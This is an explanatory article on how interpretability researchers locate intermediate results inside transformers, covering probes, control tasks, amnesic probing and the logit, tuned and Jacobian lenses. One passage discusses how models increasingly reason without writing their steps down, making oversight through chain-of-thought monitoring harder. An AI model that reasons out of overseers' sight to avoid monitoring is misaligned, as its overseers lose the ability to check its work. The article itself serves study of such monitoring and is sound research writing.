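# Activation patching and probing: how researchers find where and when a transformer computes intermediate results

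## What is an intermediate result, and what does "when" mean inside a single forward pass?

Probing and activation patching are two methods for studying what a language model computes between receiving a prompt and producing its next word. In probing, a researcher records the model's internal activations and trains a small classifier to recover some value from them. In activation patching, the researcher replaces an activation with one from a different run and measures how the output changes. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of neural networks through their internal computations. Researchers often use them to study values that the output depends on but does not include, and to find the point in the computation where the model produces those values.

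A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One run from the input tokens to these probabilities is a forward pass. To write a longer answer, the model repeats the forward pass many times, each time adding the token it just produced to the end of the input.

Some predictions seem to take more than one step. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", a model has to get from the clue to the spider and from the spider to its legs. "Spider" is an intermediate result, a value needed to reach the answer that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Researchers also call it a bridge entity when, as here, it is an unnamed thing that connects two facts. In "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =", working from the brackets outwards gives the intermediate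 results 21 and 42, then the answer, 49. Both prompts come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), in which researchers at Anthropic found signs of "spider", 21 and 42 inside models that output only the final answer.

The researcher chooses which intermediate results to expect, but the model may reach the answer another way. It could multiply out the brackets, adding 8 and 34 to get 42 without computing 21. If it adds 8, 7 and 34 in that order, it doesn't compute 42 either. The training text may also have contained so many sentences about spiders' legs that the model goes directly from "legs" and "spins webs" to "8", without computing "spider". Researchers therefore need to check whether a given model computes the expected value before asking when it does.

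Intermediate results in this sense also differ from chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. A model that writes "4 + 17 = 21" has put 21 into its output, where people can read it and later forward passes receive it as input. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the same research for general readers, contrasts this written reasoning with internal activations that let a model work with a concept without writing it out.

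### Inside a transformer

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes text-generating transformers in terms of the residual stream. At each token's position in the input, the model keeps a vector, typically a list of thousands of numbers, called the residual stream at that position. This vector starts out as the token's embedding, which the model has learned for that vocabulary item, so at first it holds little more than the token's identity. The model then applies a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position.

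A layer has two parts. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. For position *i*, the model computes a weight for every position up to and including *i*, with the weights adding up to one. It multiplies the vector at each of those positions by a learned matrix, takes the weighted sum, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. The weights depend on what the vectors contain, so at "is" the model can give "webs" a large weight and "the" almost none. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, each with its own matrices, and their outputs add together.

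The second part is the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, also called the feed-forward block), which processes each position separately. It maps the position's vector to a much longer one, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and maps the result back to the original length. It uses the same weights at every position.

Write x(i, l) for the residual stream at position i after layer l, and m(i, l) for the stream halfway through that layer. The update rule for one layer is then:

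```
m(i, l) = x(i, l−1) + Attn_l( x(1, l−1), …, x(i, l−1) )
x(i, l) = m(i, l)   + MLP_l( m(i, l) )
```

Real models also rescale the vectors before each part, a step that the formulas leave out. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), gives the same rule and says that, roughly, attention mostly routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts. For the spider prompt, attention might combine information from "spins" and "webs", an MLP might supply "spider", and an MLP in a later layer might supply the eight legs. This is a guess of the kind that activation patching and probing are meant to test.

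After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by the unembedding matrix. This gives one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. This step uses only the vector at the final position, so anything computed at earlier positions must first reach the final one through attention to affect the prediction.

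Each layer only adds to the stream, so the stream after layer l equals the original embedding plus everything that attention and the MLPs have written at that position through layer l. A value written at layer 20 will still be there at layer 40 unless a layer in between writes something that cancels it.

### The grid of layers and positions

These vectors form a grid, with one column for each position, in reading order from left to right, and one row for each layer, with the first layer at the bottom. Each cell holds the residual stream at one position after one layer. If each word counts as one token, the spider prompt has eleven columns, so a model with sixty layers has 660 cells. The prediction comes out at the top right, above "is".

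The update rule determines which cells can affect which. A cell depends directly on the cells one row down, in its own column and the columns to its left, so information moves only from lower layers to higher ones, and only to the same or later positions. Within a layer, attention runs first, and the MLP then acts on what attention wrote. Information can get from the top of the grid back to the bottom only if the model outputs a token, which starts a new column in the next forward pass. Writing "21" down makes such a difference because the number becomes available again at the first layer, so every layer can use it.

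Inside a single pass, "when" means depth. Something that happens at layer 10 can influence something that happens at layer 30, but not the reverse. Clock time is a poor guide because hardware normally processes all the positions of a prompt in parallel. The vectors above "legs" and "is" reach layer 30 at about the same moment, even though they are seven words apart in the text. Since models differ in their number of layers, researchers often give depth as a percentage. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, for instance, samples 25 evenly spaced layers and renumbers them from 0 to 100.

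Depth also limits how many steps a model can perform in sequence. A model with sixty layers can perform at most sixty attention steps and sixty MLP steps, however long the prompt is. If it computes 42 by doubling 21, the doubling has to happen in a later layer than the addition that produces 21. If the model reaches 21 very late, it may not have enough layers left to double it.

"When" can also mean the position at which a value first exists. Nothing in the column above "legs" can depend on the clue "spins webs", because those words come later in the prompt. The model might make a guess at "spins", and by "webs" it has the full clue. In the arithmetic prompt, a model cannot compute 21 before the column above the 17, 42 before the 2, or 49 before the 7.

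These are only the earliest possible positions, and the model may compute the results later. It could compute 21 in the column above the 17 and carry it forward, or it could do all three steps in the column above "=". Both procedures give the same output but differ internally, so a report that "21 appears at layer 40" is incomplete without the column. A result can also appear early in the text but late in the layers. If 21 first appears at layer 50 above the 17, the columns to the right can use it only from layer 51 upwards.

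### Computed, decodable and used

The claim that a model "has" the spider at some layer could mean any of three things. It could mean that the model has computed the value, meaning that an attention head or an MLP has written it into a residual stream. It could mean that the value has become decodable, so that some stated reading method can recover it from the activations. Or it could mean that the model causally uses the value, so that changing it in that activation changes the later computation as predicted. For example, replacing "spider" with "ant" should change the answer from 8 to 6.

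These events can happen at different times, and either of the first two can come first. A value may exist before a method detects it. The Anthropic study uses the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into scores for every token in the vocabulary. In roughly the first third of the model, its readings are noisy and mostly impossible to interpret, so a value could be present in those layers without showing up. A method can also detect a value before the model has computed it. Once attention has brought the 4 to the column of the 17, both numbers are in the same vector, and a flexible enough probe could add them itself and output 21.

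A value can also be readable in an activation when the model doesn't use it for the task at hand. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* demonstrates this by giving a model short prose passages, one of them in Spanish, with different tasks. The researchers edited the activations at the question, swapping the lens's direction for "Spanish" with its direction for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. Across eight passages, the name of the language was about equally readable in all the tasks, but the edit changed the answers on essentially every trial of the first two tasks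 and hardly at all in the others.

The model kept writing Spanish after the edit, so information about the language must have reached the output through some representation that the edit did not change. A finding about causal use is specific to the representation, activations and task tested.

The same study also includes the reverse case, in which a model uses a value that the method cannot read. When the model continued a passage made up of several lines of similar length, it broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some running measure of length. But the lens showed no numbers anywhere in the prompt, and an edit that turned every count in the forties into one in the sixties did not move the line break. When asked how long the line was, the same model answered 46, the lens showed numbers at twenty positions, and the same edit changed the answer to 65. Someone relying on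 the lens alone would have concluded that the model was not tracking length when it continued the passage.

Each event therefore needs its own evidence. Barez and colleagues similarly distinguish probing, which tests what information can be decoded from a representation, from mechanistic methods, which identify the internal mechanism that produces a behaviour. Reading methods provide evidence about decodability, and interventions such as patching provide evidence about use. Computation is the hardest of the three to establish. Ideally, researchers would find the value missing from the input to an attention head or MLP and present in its output, then see it disappear from later layers when they remove that output. Even this may not show where the model computes the value, because other components may be doing the same job. Barez and colleagues warn that an analysis can identify a real causal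 pathway and still miss others that contribute.

All this has become more pressing as models have got better at working without writing their steps down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned towards present-day safety work partly out of a growing concern that people will catch fewer problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, because the model does more of its thinking without verbalizing it. His example was Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out the reasoning in its chain of thought. He thinks this makes it more urgent to develop and deploy methods that inspect the activations directly. At OpenAI, Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models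 reason better without a chain of thought when their base versions are better at predicting text, and that some changes of architecture have the same effect. They call their measures imperfect proxies, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through written reasoning as developers scale them up.

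## How does a trained probe read a value from a layer?

Probing is one way to inspect activations directly. Suppose a researcher wants to find the 21 in "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7 =". They write several thousand prompts of the same form with different numbers, run the language model on each, and save the residual stream at one cell of the grid, say after layer 20 in the column above "=". They label each saved vector with the sum of the two numbers in that prompt's brackets. Then they fit the probe, a classifier that predicts the label from the vector, and test it on vectors from prompts that weren't used to fit it. The language model's weights stay fixed throughout.

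The standard choice is a linear classifier. For an activation vector h, it computes

```
p = softmax(W h + b)
```

W has one row for each possible value, so every value gets a score that is a weighted sum of the entries of h, plus a constant from b. The softmax turns these scores into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct values high probability:

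```
loss = −(1/n) Σ log p(correct value for prompt i | h_i)
```

For numbers, the researcher can instead use linear regression, which predicts the value as w · h + b and minimises the squared error. A nonlinear probe is usually a small MLP, softmax(W₂ g(W₁ h)), where g replaces negative entries with zero. It can find values that no weighted sum of the entries of h would reveal, but it can also compute more of the value itself, rather than just reading it from the layer.

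If the pair 4 and 17 occurs in both the training and the test prompts, a probe can succeed by memorising that this pair goes with 21. Holding out whole pairs for testing prevents this.

The researcher then repeats the procedure at every layer, with a new probe each time, and plots accuracy against depth.

### What the curve measures

Each point on the curve measures how well one type of probe, trained on a given amount of data, recovers the value from one column after one layer. The earliest decodable layer is the first at which accuracy passes a threshold that the researcher picks. Suppose accuracy in the "=" column is 40% after layer 10, 75% after layer 20 and 92% after layer 30. Of these three layers, layer 20 is the first to pass a 70% threshold, and layer 30 is the first to pass 90%. More training data or a more flexible probe could make the value decodable at an earlier layer. So could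 probing a different column, since the value may be readable in the "17" column several layers before attention copies it to the "=" column.

Small differences in probe accuracy between layers may be noise. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, a recurrent language model with two layers above its embeddings. With one random seed, the probe scored 97.48% on the first layer and 97.31% on the second. With another seed, it scored 97.38% and 97.48%, which reverses the order.

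The curve peaks at the layer where this probe reads the value most easily, which may be several layers after the one where the model computes it.

### How much of the work does the probe do?

A probe has thousands of parameters, so a high score may partly reflect what the probe has learned rather than what the layer represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from ELMo's first layer. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo's layers shouldn't encode these random tags, so a probe should score well only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control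 task.

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP scored 0.1 points higher than the linear probe on the real task (97.3% versus 97.2%), but more than 20 points higher on the random one. Its accuracy on the real task is therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's.

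Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. The linear probe was slightly less accurate (96.6%) but more selective (31.4) on ELMo's second layer than on the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a probe can identify the word itself more easily from the first layer, which helps it guess the part of speech. They also ran the same probe on a network with untrained, random weights above ELMo's embeddings. The probe scored 96.3%, almost as high as on the second layer, even though this network had learned nothing about how words combine.

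*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks for giving a word like "love" the same tag everywhere, even though it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. The best solution to such a task is to memorise a list. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on random labels can come only from the probe. Its prompting-based probe reached 74.48% on a control task, which made it look unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite.

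The control also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state from a written chain of thought will recover the answer when researchers patch it into another run. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so that position still predicts the label. All 50 probes trained on the unshuffled labels beat this control, by an average of 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

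Voita and Titov instead measure how much effort the probe needs as well as how accurate it is. Suppose Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If they both have the probe, sending a label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gives that label. A probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and 1/16 takes four. The sum over the dataset is the cross-entropy loss in bits. But Alice also has to send Bob the probe, and a probe that has memorised thousands of random tags takes many bits to describe. The description length is the total number of bits needed for the probe and the labels.

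In the version that is easier to implement, Alice never sends the probe. She sends a small first block of t₁ labels without one, which costs log₂ K bits per label when there are K possible values. Both of them train a probe on that block, use it to encode the next block, retrain on everything sent so far, and continue:

```
L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p_i(labels in block i+1 | activations in block i+1)
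```

Here p_i is the probe trained on the first i blocks. The code is short if a probe does well after few examples.

On ELMo's embeddings, Voita and Titov's MLP was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real parts of speech (93.7%), but the description length was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones, so the real ones were much easier to learn. Description length also ranked ELMo's first layer above its second, at 96 kilobits against 115, and this ranking held across random seeds. Selectivity ranks the second layer higher because it lowers a layer's score when its words are easy to identify, while description length measures only how few bits a probe needs to encode the real labels.

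Neither measure detects when the probe itself adds the 4 and the 17. Even a linear regression can do this if the stream above "=" holds both numbers as quantities along two directions, since a sum is a linear function. It would work on pairs it wasn't trained on and fail on random labels, so it would look very selective. But the same regression also gets every sum right in a text baseline, where it is given only the two numbers in the prompt and no language model is used. Its success on activations is therefore poor evidence that the model has done the addition. A text baseline is more useful for the spider prompt, where a classifier given only the words should fail on clues missing from its training data.

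Text shortcuts can also affect the shape of the curve. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) used probes to test whether a model had seen a benchmark's questions during training. Such a probe can separate two sets of questions by topic or style alone. In six audits of the open Pythia models, the accuracy available from these differences alone varied with depth by up to 29.1 percentage points. Subtracting the same baseline from every layer would therefore leave a false pattern. Estimating a separate baseline for each layer is better but adds noise. When Braun accounted for this noise, the p-value of the paper's only significant result rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

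Researchers can also leave out prompts that need no computation. If a probe on the embeddings already gets most prompts right, researchers can learn more about what the later layers do from the remaining prompts. An early and influential study of the order in which a model carries out steps used this idea.

### Does BERT work through a pipeline?

Older language software tagged the parts of speech in a sentence, then parsed its grammar, then worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (Tenney, Das and Pavlick, 2019) looked for the same order in BERT, a Google transformer trained to fill in masked words from the context on both sides.

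For each task they trained a series of probes. The first saw only the embeddings, and each later probe could use one more layer. If Δ(l) is the gain in score from adding layer l, the expected layer for the task is

```
E = Σ l · Δ(l) / Σ Δ(l),   summed from l = 1
```

For example, if the score is 80 on the embeddings and then 90, 92 and 96 after layers 1, 2 and 3, the gains are 10, 2 and 4. The expected layer is (1×10 + 2×2 + 3×4) / 16, or about 1.6. Starting the sum at layer 1 leaves out what the probe can already predict from the embeddings, which matters because Tenney and colleagues found 89% of part-of-speech tags correct from the embeddings alone.

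The averages followed the classical order of parts of speech, phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference, but individual sentences could depart from it. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first labelled Toronto as a place, and changed the label to an organisation, the sports team, only after they had identified Toronto as the thing being "smoked". *What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch model and a multilingual one, but the information for each task was spread over several layers.

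In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) reproduced the original results but rejected the interpretation. They suspected that a task's expected layer depended partly on how far apart the relevant words were. Within every length range, BERT resolved grammatical dependencies in lower layers than named entities. But the order reversed when all the dependencies spanned nine or more tokens and all the entities spanned three to five. By varying the mix of lengths, they could produce 196 different rankings of seven tasks.

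This is a serious problem for the claim that BERT follows a pipeline, and it applies equally to probing for intermediate results. A probe may find "spider" in an earlier layer than the number of legs because the model computes "spider" first, or because the clues to "spider" are closer together in the prompts. Researchers need to match the examples on this distance before they compare layers.

### Readable but unused

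Even a well-controlled probe cannot show that the model uses what the probe finds. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this by deleting the information and measuring the damage. If w is the direction that a linear probe uses to detect a two-valued property, they remove it from the activation h with

```
h' = h − (h · w / ‖w‖²) w
```

After researchers remove the direction a probe uses, a new probe can often still find the property along another direction. They remove that direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than guessing the most common label. BERT then predicts words from the modified representation.

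Deleting any directions might lower BERT's accuracy, so they also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives results for BERT's final layer. In this test, BERT could see the words it was predicting, and it got about 94% of them right before any deletion.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction without the property | Word prediction without random directions |
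|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed part of speech | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad part of speech | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe identified the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common label, but deleting this information did not harm BERT's predictions. Across the six properties studied, probe accuracy did not correlate with the damage from deletion. When BERT had to predict masked words instead, deleting information about phrase boundaries lowered its accuracy by 0.8 to 1.5 points.

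Elazar and colleagues also repeated the deletion at each layer, and their results add to the doubts about the pipeline. Tenney and colleagues had placed parts of speech first, but when the words were visible, deleting information about broad parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12. When the words were masked, deletion at layer 3 and its neighbours was among the most damaging.

If deleting a value doesn't hurt the model's performance, that is only weak evidence that the model doesn't use it. The method removes only what linear probes can find, and later layers can rebuild what was deleted. After Elazar and colleagues deleted broad parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, again with the words visible, probes on later layers lost only about 6 to 13 points. Barez and colleagues add that the model may hold a second copy of the information or reach the answer another way.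 Deletion also shows only that a model needs something in the deleted directions. Activation patching allows a more specific test, in which researchers can replace "spider" with "ant" and check for a particular new answer.

### Why a failed probe does not show absence

A probe can fail because the researcher chose the wrong quantity for it to read. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a well-known case, a small GPT model trained on Othello moves. Linear probes were only 62–75% accurate at reading whether each piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at reading whether it belonged to the player about to move. The two descriptions contain the same information once one knows whose turn it is, but a linear probe cannot easily convert one into the other because the player about to move is black on one move and white on the next.

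How well a probe reads a value also depends on the shape of the representation. Lee and colleagues list studies in which language models represent the days of the week as a circle and the numbers in two-digit sums as a spiral. A regression that fits the days in order along a straight line will do badly on a circle, but a linear classifier with a separate score for each day could still tell them apart.

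When a linear probe fails, a nonlinear one may succeed. Hewitt and Liang's simplest probe reached 89.0% accuracy at finding which word each word depends on grammatically, and an MLP with two hidden layers reached 93.9%. But the MLP also scored 92.0% on the control task, so it is hard to know how much of its advantage came from ELMo. The value may also be in a different column from the one being probed, in which case neither kind of probe would find it.

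### Encoding probes

Scores from ordinary probes also don't measure how much of an activation a value accounts for. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the speech model wav2vec2. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at the layer where accuracy was highest. The two tasks differ in their labels and difficulty, so the higher score doesn't mean that the speaker matters more to the model.

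Their encoding probe works in the opposite direction, using linear regression to reconstruct the activation from a list of candidate features, such as the speaker, the sound and the acoustic properties of the recording. The researchers measure the share of the activation's variance that the reconstruction fails to explain. They then drop one group of features, refit the regression, and see how much this share rises. The rise measures what that group contributes beyond all the others.

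In the original wav2vec2, speaker identity contributed less to the encoding probe's reconstruction than either speech sounds or acoustics, even though the ordinary probe scored high on speaker identity. The two probes differed most in a version fine-tuned to identify speakers. An ordinary probe could still read speech sounds from its top layers, but dropping the sounds from the encoding probe made almost no difference there. In BERT, grammatical features improved the reconstruction even when the regression already had information about each word's identity. This is evidence against the idea that probes find grammar only by recognising words, the concern that motivated control tasks.

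Shen and colleagues stress that their method is observational and cannot show what a model uses. Its results also depend on which features the researcher includes and how they represent them. For example, a researcher studying 4 + 17 = 21 could give an encoding probe all three numbers, with a separate on-off variable for every possible number, and test whether the sum explains anything that the two original numbers do not. If it does, the activation contains more than separate traces of 4 and 17. But if the model stores 21 as a quantity along one direction, the variables for 4 and 17 can together reproduce it, and the test will miss a sum that the model has computed.

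## What can be read from a layer without training a probe for each value?

A probe finds only what someone trained it to find. Other methods turn an activation into words and need no labels. Some, called lenses, score every token in the model's vocabulary, and researchers look for intermediate results among the highest-scoring tokens. Others describe the activation in a few sentences.

### The logit lens

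The blogger nostalgebraist described the simplest of these methods in *interpreting GPT* (2020). The logit lens takes the model's output step, which rescales a vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U, and applies it to the residual stream h after an earlier layer:

```
logit lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(h) )
```

The logit lens requires no training. In GPT-2, its readings typically go from nonsense in the lowest layers to words of roughly the right kind, and then to good guesses at the next token. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the top token was at first "oreceptor", then changed to the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

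It is a little surprising that the logit lens works, since W_U only receives final-layer vectors during training. nostalgebraist gave two reasons why it does. Each layer adds to the stream instead of replacing it, so a direction that stands for "spider" in the last layer tends to stand for it a few layers earlier too. Training also usually penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. But a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly the same thing, and the logit lens would then return gibberish.

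Something like this seems to happen in early layers. Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 in GPT-Neo-2.7B. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), they also found that the lens favours certain tokens regardless of the input and fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. If the logit lens doesn't show "spider" at layer 10, that is very weak evidence that "spider" isn't there.

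A word can also appear late in one column because the model copied it late from another. nostalgebraist gave GPT-2 a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and then repeated it up to "say". In the last column, "plasma" ranked first only in the final few layers. In the column above the first "plasma", the word kept a high rank through much of the network. GPT-2 apparently copied the word from that column to the last one only near the end of the network.

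### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to correct for the differences between layers. Their tuned lens first translates the activation with a matrix A_l and a constant vector b_l, which they fit separately for each layer l:

```
tuned lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(A_l h + b_l) )
```

Training adjusts only A_l and b_l to bring the lens's probabilities as close as possible to the model's final probabilities. It needs no labelled data because the model's own output is the target. The trained lens gave sensible predictions at depths where the logit lens failed, and its predictions generally moved smoothly towards the final output.

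However, this is the wrong target for finding intermediate results. Suppose that the answer to a question is "red", and that the model reaches it by first working out "Mars". A middle layer may contain "Mars" along with some signs that the answer will be a colour, probably red. During training, a map that outputs "Mars" at this position incurs a large loss because "Mars" is unlikely to be the next token, while a map that outputs "red" incurs a small one. So the map learns to turn evidence about the answer into the answer. The tuned lens is in effect a probe whose label is the next token, and like the probe that adds 4 and 17 by itself, it can do part of the model's computation.

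In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found this pattern. On a question of this kind, the tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards. On several of their prompts, the intermediate result appeared in some layers but ranked below predictions of the output.

In roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from the vector b_l. That vector is the same for every prompt, so the tuned lens made better predictions without extracting any more information from the activation.

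### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues introduced their own lens in July 2026. It ranks tokens by how much an activation would, on average, push the model towards producing them, immediately or later in the text.

Start with x(i, l), the residual stream at position i after layer l, and add a small vector δ to it. The remaining layers pass the change on, so the final-layer stream shifts at position i and at the positions after it. If δ is small enough, the shift at a position j is approximately linear in δ:

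```
shift in x(j, L) ≈ [ ∂x(j, L) / ∂x(i, l) ] δ,   for j ≥ i
```

Here L is the last layer, and the matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Its entry in row a and column b is the change in entry a of the final vector per unit change in entry b of the earlier vector.

A Jacobian from one prompt mixes up what an activation generally does with what this prompt makes of it. In the spider prompt, a stronger "spider" may mainly make "8" more likely. In a story or a biology textbook it will have other effects, but across many texts it should tend to make the word "spider" more likely. To isolate this general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues average over positions and over 1,000 pieces of text, each 128 tokens long:

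```
J_l = average of ∂x(j, L) / ∂x(i, l)   over texts, i, and j ≥ i
```

To read an activation, they replace all the layers above l with this one matrix, then apply the model's usual output step:

```
Jacobian lens(h) = softmax( W_U norm(J_l h) )
```

If J_l is the identity matrix I, then J_l h = h and the formula is the logit lens. The update rule for the residual stream shows what the logit lens leaves out:

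```
x(i, L) = x(i, l) + everything that later layers add at position i

∂x(i, L) / ∂x(i, l) = I + ∂(those additions) / ∂x(i, l)
```

The logit lens keeps I and drops the rest, as if the later layers would add the same things whatever h was. It also ignores the effects on later positions. Near the top of the model there are few additions left to ignore, so the two lenses nearly agree. In the last layer a change at one position affects no other position, and they agree exactly. (The official code, which *REVEAL* (2026) follows, sums over j instead of averaging, so that J_l is then exactly I.)

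A made-up model with two entries in its stream shows the difference. Suppose that the output step reads "spider" from the first entry, but layer 20 stores it in the second, so that h = (0, 1). The logit lens gives "spider" a raw score of 0. Now suppose that later layers, on average, add 0.8 times the second entry to the first. Then

```
J = | 1  0.8 |        J h = (0.8, 1)
    | 0   1  |
```

and before rescaling, "spider" scores 0.8. But if the later layers add 0.8 times the second entry in half of all texts and subtract it in the other half, the average effect is zero, J is the identity again, and "spider" disappears from the reading.

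Real models show a lot of this cancellation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) used the lens to map activations in Qwen3.6-27B across 39 layers. The top token matched the model's final output only 2% of the time. Yet on a prompt about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the top token was "Italy". Averaging had destroyed most of the vector and left the few directions that have a similar effect in different texts. Agreement with the output is therefore a poor test of whether a lens can find intermediate results.

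For each text, computing J_l takes one backward pass through the model per entry of the residual stream, which means thousands of passes for a large model. Researchers do this only once, and each reading afterwards takes one extra matrix multiplication. In Gurnee and colleagues' tests, computing J_l from ten texts was enough for the lens to beat the other two.

### One forward pass, several apparent depths

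Three lenses applied to the same activations gave different results on the Mars question. The Jacobian lens gave "color" in layers a little above 38% depth, then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" over the same upper layers, but below 58% it gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea", so it showed nothing relevant in the first half of the model. Someone using only the tuned lens would think that the model had the answer a little over a third of the way up and perhaps never needed Mars.

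Gurnee and colleagues repeated the comparison on six sets of prompts, each with a known one-token intermediate result, and measured how often each lens ranked that token near the top at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step factual questions and word associations, and substantial for the other four sets, which included arithmetic and rhyming. The tuned lens did worst, and almost never ranked the intermediate result near the top in the association and rhyming prompts. At the positions they tested in those prompts, the next token was a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict the next token would tend to rank those tokens highest.

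The ranking changes if the lenses have to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is then the best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is the worst at most depths. Gurnee and colleagues see this poor result as a point in favour of their Jacobian lens, and they have some causal evidence for that view. Removing its direction for the intermediate result from the activations changed the output on two-step questions about twice as much as removing the direction from either of the other lenses.

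This ordering doesn't hold for every model. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) tests language models that receive images through an added component, checking whether "dog" outranks "cat" more often on image patches showing dogs than on patches showing cats. In one model, the Jacobian lens distinguished dog patches from cat patches from the first layer, while the logit lens was unreliable before about layer 50. In Qwen models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the Jacobian lens was weak and got weaker with depth, and the logit lens worked better in late layers.

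Even with the Jacobian lens, the result depends on the layer where its Jacobians end. Wang and Reid studied Ouro-2.6B, a transformer that runs its 48 layers four times in each forward pass. A lens fitted to the end of the fourth loop produced only punctuation throughout the first three loops. When they fitted a separate lens to the end of each loop, meaningful words appeared from the second loop onwards. Someone using only the first lens would have placed the model's work at least two loops too late.

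### What the Jacobian lens misses

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens is most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. In later layers, its readings become predictions of the next token. Its readings in earlier layers are noisy, and it isn't clear whether those layers lack nameable concepts or the lens can't detect them.

Gurnee and colleagues have one piece of evidence that something in the model changes near 38% depth. They filled the gap in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. At each layer, they measured where the activation lay on the line between the two pure versions, without using a lens. In early layers, its position changed smoothly with the proportions. From about 38% depth onwards, it stayed close to one country or the other and switched sharply between them.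 The lens becomes readable at around the depth where the model settles on one interpretation, although the early layers could still contain other concepts in a form that the lens misses.

A mathematical analysis from August 2026 favours the view that the lens itself is at fault. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, compare J_l with the best possible linear prediction of the future. Let y be the average of the final-layer streams at the current and later positions. The matrix that best predicts y from h, in the sense of least squares, is

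```
W* = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹
```

By Stein's lemma, the average Jacobian J_l equals W* if h is normally distributed. In that case the Jacobian lens is also a predictor, but it predicts an average over what is coming instead of the next token. In a real model, activations aren't normally distributed, so J_l differs from W*, and the layers above are nonlinear, so even W* would be only an approximation. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were smaller in layers closer to the output. This suggests that early layers are hard to read because so many nonlinear layers lie between them and the output.

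The analysis treats y as a function of h alone, but in a transformer y also depends on the residual streams at other positions. A derivative holds those streams fixed, while a regression on h lets them vary with h, so J_l and W* can differ even when all the variables are normally distributed.

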